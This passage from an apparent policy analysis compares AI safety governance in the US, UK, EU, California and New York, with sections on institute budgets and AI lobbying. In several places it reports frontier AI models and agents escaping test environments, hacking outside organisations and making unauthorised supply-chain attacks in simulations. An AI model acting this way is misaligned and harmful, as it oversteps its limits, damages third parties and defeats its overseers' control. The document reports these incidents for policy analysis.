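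Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, went to court for the documents, and the government quickly handed over 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus published them and found them almost entirely blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) says he learned almost nothing from them except the names of two officials involved.

According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the White House had previewed the framework to a selected group of companies in August and had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for smaller government, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they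 warned that sharing it with only the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture".

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. Developers who knew the test questions could train their models to do well or badly on them, and hostile governments could learn what the NSA looks for. The coalition accepted that officials might have to withhold parts of the document. But security hardly requires the government to hide how long a review takes, how it chooses trusted partners or whether a company can appeal. Large developers that know these rules can plan a launch around them. Small developers lose little by not knowing them if their models fall far below the threshold, but the threshold is also secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the framework actually protects incumbents.

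### The accord of September 2026

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems. Trump responded on 29 September by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models do not break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outsider should check it again. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes the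 problems found. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

On paper, the accord improves on the promises of 2023 because it asks for internal audits, which most companies' safety frameworks had not provided for. But as with the earlier commitments, no one has to check whether the companies comply. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

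### One institute, three names

The Commerce Department founded the AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023, days after Biden's order, to do much of the testing the order had assigned to NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute examine their models before and after release. By the end of that year it had published the results of tests it ran with its British counterpart on one model from each company. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025.

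In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) announced that CAISI would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. The institute kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued, although many people had taken the loss of the word "safety" as the end of its purpose. That September OpenAI credited CAISI with finding security flaws in ChatGPT agent, which the company then fixed.

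The bigger change in 2025 was in what the institute published. Its best-known report that year found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were weaker and less secure than American ones, and Lutnick presented it as proof of American superiority. The findings may well be right, but publishing them took no courage because no American developer had reason to object.

The table codes each feature of the institute separately.

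| | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 to June 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 to March 2026 | CAISI and then CAISSI, since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | Safety guidelines and tests | Voluntary standards, contact with industry, tests for national security risks | Similar on paper, but the NSA decides which models the new review covers |
| **Leadership and staff** | A permanent director until February 2025 | The same unit within NIST | Two directors gone within months, other departures, no permanent head |
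| **Budget** | Up to $10 million for 2024 | About the same | $10 million a year |
| **Testing agreements** | OpenAI and Anthropic | The same two | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added in May 2026 |
| **Published tests** | Claude and OpenAI models | Mainly Chinese models | Stopped in June 2026 |

CAISI grew weaker in nearly every respect in the spring of 2026, but it did gain from the agreements of 5 May. EY, the accounting firm, describes them as giving the institute access to frontier models before release. With these agreements, CAISI had arrangements with most of the leading American developers.

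Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, started as director of CAISI on a Monday in April and was out by Thursday. According to the *Washington Post*'s anonymous sources, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), White House officials objected to his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a Commerce official as saying that the department had decided to go in another direction. Chris Fall took the post instead and resigned in July. The department gave CyberScoop no reason and said that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also run CAISI for the time being.

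In June the institute stopped publishing its test results. *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), from the small news tracker The Standing, attributes the halt to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials, who wanted to implement the new order first. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026) of 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about the reports. The institute had not resumed publishing five months after the halt.

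Those two White House officials also gained influence over the institute's staff. Lutnick invited them in April to help manage the institute, and in October the administration planned to have three senior institute officials report to them, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By then the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had ordered the government on 29 September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. The institute's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the same AP story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

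CAISSI meets none of the conditions that would have refuted the seventh prediction. It lost an expert director within days, has access to models only by agreement, and publishes nothing. Its budget has stayed at about $10 million since 2024, while the models have become capable enough to break into well-defended networks. The institute is three years old, so a slow start alone does not explain this record.

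Some people who spoke to the Associated Press expect closer ties to the White House to bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. They may be right, but a unit whose staff answer to the president's aides will find it harder to report problems at companies the president favours. By Olson's reasoning, hardly anyone should fight for the institute's budget, yet OpenAI publicly asked for more money and support for it, though the institute's defenders have so far won neither.

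### Four explanations for the swings

Of the four explanations, a change of party best accounts for the January 2025 repeal. Trump had promised voters he would revoke the order, and he did so on his first day, along with dozens of unrelated orders. Some AI companies surely welcomed the repeal, but he would very probably have gone ahead even if they had said nothing, so it is weak evidence of capture. Order 14179 is also weak evidence, because the parts that pleased companies also matched the Republican platform.

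A change of party cannot explain the second swing, since the same president abolished the first scheme and created the second. Opinion within his party may have contributed. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) says in its headline that "much of MAGA favors AI regulation", so Trump could tighten policy without defying all his supporters.

The best evidence for capture is the phone calls of May 2026. A few rich men with a direct interest reached the president overnight and stopped a signing that the White House had already announced to guests. But they won less than it seemed at the time, because Trump signed nearly the same text twelve days later. If Meta and xAI had captured the policy, there would have been no order at all, and if OpenAI had captured it, the May signing would have gone ahead and the institute would have a larger budget. Peltzman's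 version of the theory, in which officials give each group part of what it wants, fits much better, because some companies got a shorter review, others got common rules, and none got everything it wanted.

Accusations of regulatory capture are also too common to be useful by themselves. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as quoted by the law firm Jones Walker. Eleven months later the 28 organisations feared that secrecy would lead to capture by the large developers that had been shown the framework. Testing either charge would require comparing what each company asked for with what the framework contains.

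Reaction to visible incidents explains much of the timing. Order 14409 came about two months after the Mythos announcement and deals with hacking, the danger in the headlines. No such order followed when Anthropic and OpenAI adopted their safeguards against biological weapons in 2025, although a biological attack could kill far more people than a cyberattack. This is close to the comparison needed to test the sixth prediction, between a famous danger and an obscure one of similar gravity, and it supports the prediction.

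The comparison is imperfect because the biological safeguards were only precautions, whereas Epoch AI's review partly confirmed what Anthropic had said about Mythos Preview. Officials who acted on Mythos may have been responding to better evidence as well as to more prominent news coverage.

Trump set the deadline for the framework on 2 June, before it became known that AI agents had breached several companies. Officials completed the framework weeks after the breaches, as *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out, but they would have had to meet the deadline anyway, so the timing doesn't show that the breaches led to the framework. The accord is a better example of incidents leading to policy, because it came after a summer of such incidents and specifically asks companies to stop their models from hacking by accident.

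Incidents seem to influence when the government acts more than how firmly it acts. The evidence of danger was stronger in September than in June, because by then models had caused breaches. If the government were matching its response to the risk, the September measure should have been the tougher one, but it was a page of promises with no penalty for breaking them.

Learning is the hardest explanation to judge, because the evidence for it would be in documents the government has kept secret. The move from computing power to tested ability looks like a lesson from experience. So does the attention to early access, since officials would have learned less about Mythos from written reports than from using it. The administration also accepted some embarrassment by adopting a review of its own after boasting of cutting red tape, as a government that had changed its mind for good reasons might.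 But learning doesn't explain why it dropped biology, replaced a duty to report with an invitation, or silenced the body that runs the tests. An administration eager to learn would also have had good reason to keep a director who had worked at two of the leading companies.

### Why the administration built a second scheme

Trump signed Order 14409 less than 17 months after revoking Order 14110. Market failure explains why a scheme like the new order's was needed. Anthropic could decide for itself whom to trust with Mythos Preview, but the banks, hospitals and power companies that hackers might attack had no say unless Anthropic invited them. Anthropic's restraint also could not bind whichever developer next reached the same ability. A rule for all developers also protects a careful company from losing ground, which may be why OpenAI supported one, though a leading company may also have less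 public-spirited reasons.

However, a need for rules doesn't by itself produce them. The biological danger created the same need in 2025 but didn't get the same response. Olson's work on interest groups suggests this is because the people a pandemic would kill are scattered and unorganised, while the likely victims of hacking include the government itself and industries with lobbyists. Order 14409 names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

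Officials also had something to gain. Biden's scheme gave the government reports, while Trump's gives it the models themselves and a say in who else receives them early. The NSA could benefit in ways unrelated to safety from having a powerful hacking model a few weeks before almost anyone else, though the order does call for limits on how agencies use the models. Wolf's account of government failure would lead us to expect such a scheme, because it adds to officials' powers and resources while leaving them answerable to few people. This does not mean that officials invented the danger, and early access also helps the government fix weaknesses in its networks before attackers find them.

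The evidence here counts against the strong version of the government-failure lens, because a president who disliked regulation signed an order that Musk and Zuckerberg had urged him to drop. The weaker version fits better, since the scheme was narrow, secret and dependent on officials' discretion. Security could explain some of that secrecy without any government failure, but it doesn't easily explain why CAISI had to stop publishing altogether. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some of the same models for the same dangerous skills, and it published its results for OpenAI's newest ones in December.

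## The United Kingdom, the European Union and US states compared

The UK's institute kept publishing after the American one stopped, so at least part of the US federal record reflects choices that the UK government did not make. Between 2023 and 2026, the UK, the EU, California and New York dealt with the same few companies and the same models as the US federal government. If the government-failure lens applies to governments in general, their rules should have weakened and their agencies declined in much the same way.

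### Britain: a strong tester without a law

In early 2023 a Conservative government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute later that year. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. It made no change comparable to Trump's repeal of Biden's order, but unlike Trump, it had never campaigned against its predecessor's AI policy.

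The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, just after a summit in Paris at which Britain and the United States both refused to sign the closing statement. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, accepts that this might be mostly rebranding. But he notes that the institute also said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although it had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, two subjects the Trump administration particularly disliked. The institute kept its work on hacking, biology and chemistry, where the worst dangers of frontier AI lie.

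The United Kingdom also kept its capacity to test frontier AI. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its researchers studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) calls the institute's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world. The government is promoting its own institute, but the Associated Press's finding that the American institute has about an eighth of the British institute's budget supports the claim. That finding also implies that Britain spends roughly $80 million a year on its institute.

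The institute still names companies when it publishes. In the spring of 2026 it tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview on 95 hacking exercises, and GPT-5.5 solved an average of 71.4 per cent of the hardest ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In September the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (corrupting software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It also published an account of an AI agent misbehaving during one of the institute's own tests. In December it added the Zero Energy results for GPT-6.2 Astra. An agency that wanted to please the companies or protect its own reputation would have withheld some of these findings.

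Of the agencies compared here, the British institute comes closest to refuting the seventh prediction, that such bodies will lack staff, independence and public output. It falls short because the government gave it no legal right to demand models. It relies on companies agreeing to show it unreleased ones, and a company that disliked its findings could stop doing so.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules on the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the idea more cautiously. In August 2025 Kraus found that the government was still delaying a bill, although it had published an AI Opportunities Action Plan. This fits well with Wolf's account, in which politicians earn credit for announcing a policy and little for carrying it out. It fits equally well with Kraus's suggestion that foreign leaders who want to soothe tensions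 with Trump may hesitate to push AI policies he opposes. If that is the reason, the delay reflects American power more than the behaviour of British politicians.

### The EU: binding duties and a delay that missed them

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mostly regulates particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices, but also has a chapter on general-purpose models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* gives the thresholds. The European AI Office, which supervises these models within the European Commission, counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The threshold in Biden's revoked order was ten times that figure.

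*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack. The risks include help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

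France nearly kept these duties out of the Act. Kraus recounts that France had proposed extending the law to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later joined Germany and Italy in arguing for self-regulation. In the meantime, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs, and he warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". Mistral is a clear example of a concentrated interest with ties to government. The duties still survived, although the heaviest of them apply only to the most powerful models.

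In July 2025 the Commission released a voluntary code of practice that explains how a developer can comply. Euronews (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign, and the Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code restricts innovation. No leading Chinese developer appears on the list. A company that does not sign must still meet the duties but has to prove compliance some other way. The safety chapter was a modest step for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because they had already published safety frameworks.

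Developers have owed these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. By then it had proposed a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, which many people expected to weaken the whole Act. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties on "high-risk" uses of AI would have begun. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, a delay of 12 months. The package also softened a duty to train staff and moved machinery out of most of the Act and into its own safety law.

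None of this postponed the frontier duties, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The package also gave the AI Office more to supervise, including systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. But it removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, which matters for frontier models because the code will stay voluntary.

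Officials justified the delay by saying that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Both claims were true, but the EU was responsible for both problems. This is an ordinary government failure, in which a legislature sets deadlines that the bodies implementing its law cannot meet.

The AI Office is better placed than its American counterpart, though it is still small. In the spring of 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. On 31 July the EU introduced an enforcement team of 38 (McNeil 2026, Associated Press). A study cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The July regulation urges the Commission to provide enough money and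 permanent experts, but leaves the amount to be set in the ordinary budget.

Enforcement began quickly. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents AI companies before the regulator, and he had found the supervisors very cooperative until then.

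In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations during the summer. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) adds that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and demanded more. The American institute has no power to demand documents. The Commission is asking whether models can break out of the environments they run in, who evaluates them from outside and how companies monitor their use.

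Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. If the exemption covers those tests, the EU can regulate a model once it is on sale but not when the same model breaks into other people's computers during a laboratory test.

### California and New York: what survived the governors

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power to train. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, they would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and show the attorney general the auditor's unredacted report on request.

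Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds a revenue test that limits its main duties to even fewer companies. The duties had changed much more than the scope, so his 2024 objection does not explain why he signed one bill and vetoed the other.

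California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and comply with a safety framework (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). The framework must address catastrophic risks, meaning those of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage (Law Commentary, *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*). Developers must publish a report before they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must not punish whistleblowers. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025).

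The audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on unreasonably risky releases were gone, and the penalties were smaller. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused serious harm could have cost a developer 10 per cent of what it spent on computing power to train the model, which would be at least $10 million for a model just over the threshold. Europe's law is harsher than either, with a maximum fine of $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

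New York followed a similar path. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law. The amended version drops the release ban, applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, which is stricter than California's rule, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

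Both governors therefore removed the clauses that could have stopped a release and kept the ones that require disclosure. This fits the fifth prediction, that rules will bend towards the firms they govern. Learning is another possible explanation in California, where Newsom asked a group of experts for advice after his veto, and their June 2025 report recommended starting with transparency. Experts had also disagreed about SB 1047. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, while Fei-Fei Li, another leading researcher who later co-led Newsom's group, opposed it. The removal of the clauses would be stronger evidence of capture if independent experts had agreed that they should stay.

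Little is publicly known yet about how California enforces SB 53. The best-known complaint under the law, the Midas Project's over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, has led to no publicly known penalty. According to the summary in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. ZwillGen notes that the first anonymised totals are due only from 1 January 2027.

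California's law may have the same gap as Europe's. One kind of reportable incident is a model deceptively getting around its developer's controls, but only "outside of testing", in the words of Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). The statute exempts only tests designed to provoke such deception, so OpenAI could not simply assume that the exemption covered the Hugging Face breach. Even so, legislators in both places seem to have assumed that a model inside a laboratory could not harm outsiders.

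### From company promise to legal duty

The safety framework began as Anthropic's idea in 2023. Companies promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to each write one, the EU made a framework part of its code of practice in July 2025, and California made it compulsory that September. Frameworks helped legislators with what Hadfield and Freedman call the technical deficit, because California could require each company to choose its own tests and hold the company to them, without having to decide which tests a model should pass.

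The drawback is that the company also chooses how hard the tests are. If one developer promises an outside evaluation before every release and skips it once, while another never promises any, only the first has broken the law. A developer can also legally lower its standards if it publishes the new framework within 30 days of a material change, according to the National Law Review. Europe's law leaves developers less room to set weak standards, because Article 55 requires them to reduce systemic risks whatever their frameworks contain.

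Companies changed their behaviour around the time these duties began, mostly in their written policies and reports. Eight more Seoul signatories published frameworks while the EU and California were drafting their rules, and xAI set its numerical limits weeks after it signed the EU's safety chapter. Some safety reports were late or missing in 2025, but OpenAI published its report on GPT-5.3-Codex with the model in February 2026, when California's law was in force.

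Anthropic released version 3.0 less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The new version added disclosure and removed the promise to pause, and a law that requires disclosure and punishes broken promises would encourage both changes. But Anthropic's staff were apparently discussing such a change months before anyone knew what SB 53 would require, so the law can at most have contributed to it.

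There is less evidence that the new duties changed how companies handle dangerous models. The duties did not prevent the breaches in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's training pause and Anthropic's delay, the costliest precautions of the year, went beyond what California's statute required. European pressure may have contributed to both decisions, since the AI Office was asking the two companies about containment that autumn, but OpenAI paused before the first formal request.

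### The five records side by side

| | Rule adopted | Rule weakened | Capacity kept | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US federal government** | Reporting duty in 2023; voluntary review of hacking ability in 2026 | Revoked the reporting duty in January 2025 | Little: about $10 million a year, no permanent head, no published tests since June 2026 | No penalty in the 2026 order, though officials used export controls against Anthropic |
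| **United Kingdom** | No binding rule on frontier models in the institute's first years | Delayed its promised bill; dropped bias from the institute's work | Strong: about eight times the American budget, regular publication | None; the institute tests by agreement |
| **European Union** | Duties for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover | Delayed high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months; kept frontier duties on schedule | Moderate: 40 safety staff in spring 2026, then an enforcement team of 38 | Formal requests since August 2026; inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic |
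| **California** | SB 53: published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Vetoed SB 1047's audits, shutdown rule and release ban | No testing body; relies on the attorney general and the emergency office | Fines of up to $1 million per violation; none publicly known |
| **New York** | RAISE Act: similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Dropped the release ban; cut the maximum first fine from $10 million to $1 million | New office in the financial regulator | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

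### Governments in general, or one government?

Only the US federal government revoked a reporting duty that was already in force, removed an expert director within days and stopped its testers from publishing. The weakness of the American institute is therefore evidence about one government, or one administration, more than about governments in general. Delaying or weakening rules was more widespread, and it was not limited to Republicans. Britain postponed its bill, and two Democratic governors cut the clauses that large developers had most reason to fear.

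The EU is the main exception, and government failure could explain why. The frontier duties fall mostly on American companies, while the high-risk duties fall on thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers, who vote in European elections or employ people who do. Legislators gave relief to these businesses but not to OpenAI. France's change of position also fits, since it came after the country had an AI company of its own. But a more charitable explanation fits the same facts. Europeans would suffer from an AI disaster and receive little of the profit from AI, so their governments have good reason to demand more safety than American ones do.

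Under both accounts, governments with less at stake in the industry should regulate it more strictly. The five records roughly fit this pattern. The EU has few frontier developers and the toughest law, while the US federal government, which sees the industry as a source of national power, relies on requests.

The same order could result from how each place makes law. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting duty with one signature. The Commission needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to postpone part of the AI Act, and even an urgent measure took about eight months. Carpenter and Moss warned that a rule may last through inertia alone. The frontier duties may have survived partly because reopening them would have risked missing the deadline for the whole package.

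California helps a little to separate the two explanations. It is home to most of the leading American developers, so it shares the federal government's stake in the industry, but it acted by statute, as the EU did. Its law is mild and has survived so far. This suggests that how a government makes law affects whether a rule survives, while its stake in the industry affects how strict the rule is. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on one state and one year of enforcement, and because I.M.J. McInnis's point about companies shaping the political climate applies to California as much as to the federal government.

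The five records are also not independent of one another. New York's governor asked for California's text. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's background paper for legislators, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), presented state action as a response to the dismantling of federal efforts. If California legislated for that reason, its law is partly a product of the federal failure and not an independent success. Kraus reports that the Trump administration lobbied against implementing the AI Act, and the administration has also tried to override state laws. The companies also link the jurisdictions, because a framework that OpenAI writes for the EU will also serve in California, which makes it easier for the next legislature to require one.

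## Lobbying, federal bills and government pressure on companies

A federal law could override the state laws in California and New York, and several AI companies and investors have spent heavily to get one. Their campaign is a good test of the fifth prediction, that rules will come to favour the firms they govern. Federal officials have also pressured AI companies, which bears on the eighth prediction, that officials will use safety powers for other purposes.

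### Lobbying in Washington

Companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. OpenAI and Anthropic each increased their spending about elevenfold in two years.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | $0.26 million | $1.76 million | About $3 million |
| **Anthropic** | $0.28 million | $0.72 million | About $3.1 million |
| **Meta** | $19.3 million | $24.4 million | About $26 million |

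Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, so its total is not comparable with the other two. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in lobbying spending by 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations from January to March 2026.

The disclosures list the bills and subjects a company lobbied on but not which side it took. A company that spent $1 million asking for stricter tests would file much the same report as one that spent $1 million opposing them, so the totals measure only how much effort companies put into lobbying.

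### Two networks with opposite aims

Election spending is easier to interpret because the donors announce what they want. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs started in August 2025, favours light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. (Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.) Public First, a rival network started a few months later, favours stronger safeguards.

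Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them. These four people supplied about 93 per cent of the money. Olson's theory would predict this, since a few people with a lot at stake can act without organising a large group. The network claimed in April to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Part of the difference may be money given to its affiliated nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors.

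In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to the other network. WYSU (2026) reports that Anthropic did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation had vast resources. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company has barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections, although Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC side. The restriction may achieve less than it appears to, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money to pay for its other work, leaving more of its remaining funds for elections.

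The two networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. According to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, both support some guardrails, including protections for children online, and their main dispute is over whether federal rules should override state ones (preemption).

### What the money bought

By early December, Citation Needed had counted $37.6 million of spending by Leading the Future's committees across 50 races. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which uses the same federal filings, put Public First's spending at $26.8 million by 11 November. The table lists some of the main races.

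| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores; Public First spent $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future spent $5.2 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost by 4.4 points |
| Montana's 1st District | Leading the Future spent $590,000 for Aaron Flint, a Republican | Flint lost |
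| Florida's 25th District | Leading the Future spent $310,000 for Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat; Public First spent $857,000 for his Republican opponent | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First spent $274,000 for Pete Ricketts, a Republican | Ricketts won |
| Texas's 10th District, Republican primary | Leading the Future spent $748,000 for Chris Gober | Gober won |

Bores was the obvious target because he had co-written New York's RAISE Act. His defeat was not a clear victory for Leading the Future, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). If the $8.2 million was meant to keep supporters of regulation out of Congress, it failed. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future in the race and did not get the result it wanted either. One critic told Axios that Leading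 the Future had not celebrated the result because it knew it was not responsible for it (Axios, 2026, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*).

Leading the Future became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In South Carolina, the contested race that received the most, the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, used the money against her opponent by calling her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and on election night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Stan reports that Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent.

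PaidForPolitics calculates that 69 per cent of the Leading the Future network's general-election money in decided races backed winners, and its *Scorecard* gives 44 per cent for all outside money. But Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, and a group can raise its success rate by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. The 69 per cent also leaves out Building the Future, a committee the network created late in the campaign, which spent $2.5 million. If nearly all of that went to Graham, the share falls to about half.

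These figures may leave out most of the industry's effort against state regulation. Public Citizen, a watchdog group, reports that Meta alone was spending $65 million on state-level super PACs to oppose legislators who support AI rules. That is more than Leading the Future's committees spent on all federal races combined.

### Why spending does not prove influence

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to political groups, and argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. The total is well documented, but it does not by itself show that the money changed policy, because donors look for politicians who already agree with them.

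Suppose a network supports 50 winning candidates and 40 of them later vote for preemption. If 38 of the 40 had promised to do so before they received any money, the network probably changed very few votes. It may still have changed who won seats in Congress, but only if its money decided close races, and Leading the Future mostly stayed out of those.

Officials can also influence donors. When Leading the Future launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it would align with the position of David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI. If donors adopt an official's policy, their agreement with him is not evidence that they bought his support.

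The money may still have had an effect. A legislator who watched the campaign against Bores might drop a bill, and no filing would record it. The $20 million that Leading the Future still holds could sway legislators as much as the $37.6 million it spent. Spending can also influence politicians without persuading voters about AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement for Gober that praised him as a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. It didn't tell voters his views on regulation, but Gober could easily find out who had paid for it.

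Changes of position would be better evidence. If legislators whom the network threatened dropped their support for AI rules, while similar legislators whom it ignored kept theirs, the threat would be the most likely cause. Documents would be stronger evidence still, such as a company's draft clause that reappears in a law after independent experts advised against it. Pressure failed in one case in Utah. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He instead campaigned against the AI super PACs and won his race for the state Senate, according to Axios.

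### Preemption

The industry's clearest request has been for a federal law that overrides state AI rules. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal testing institute. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

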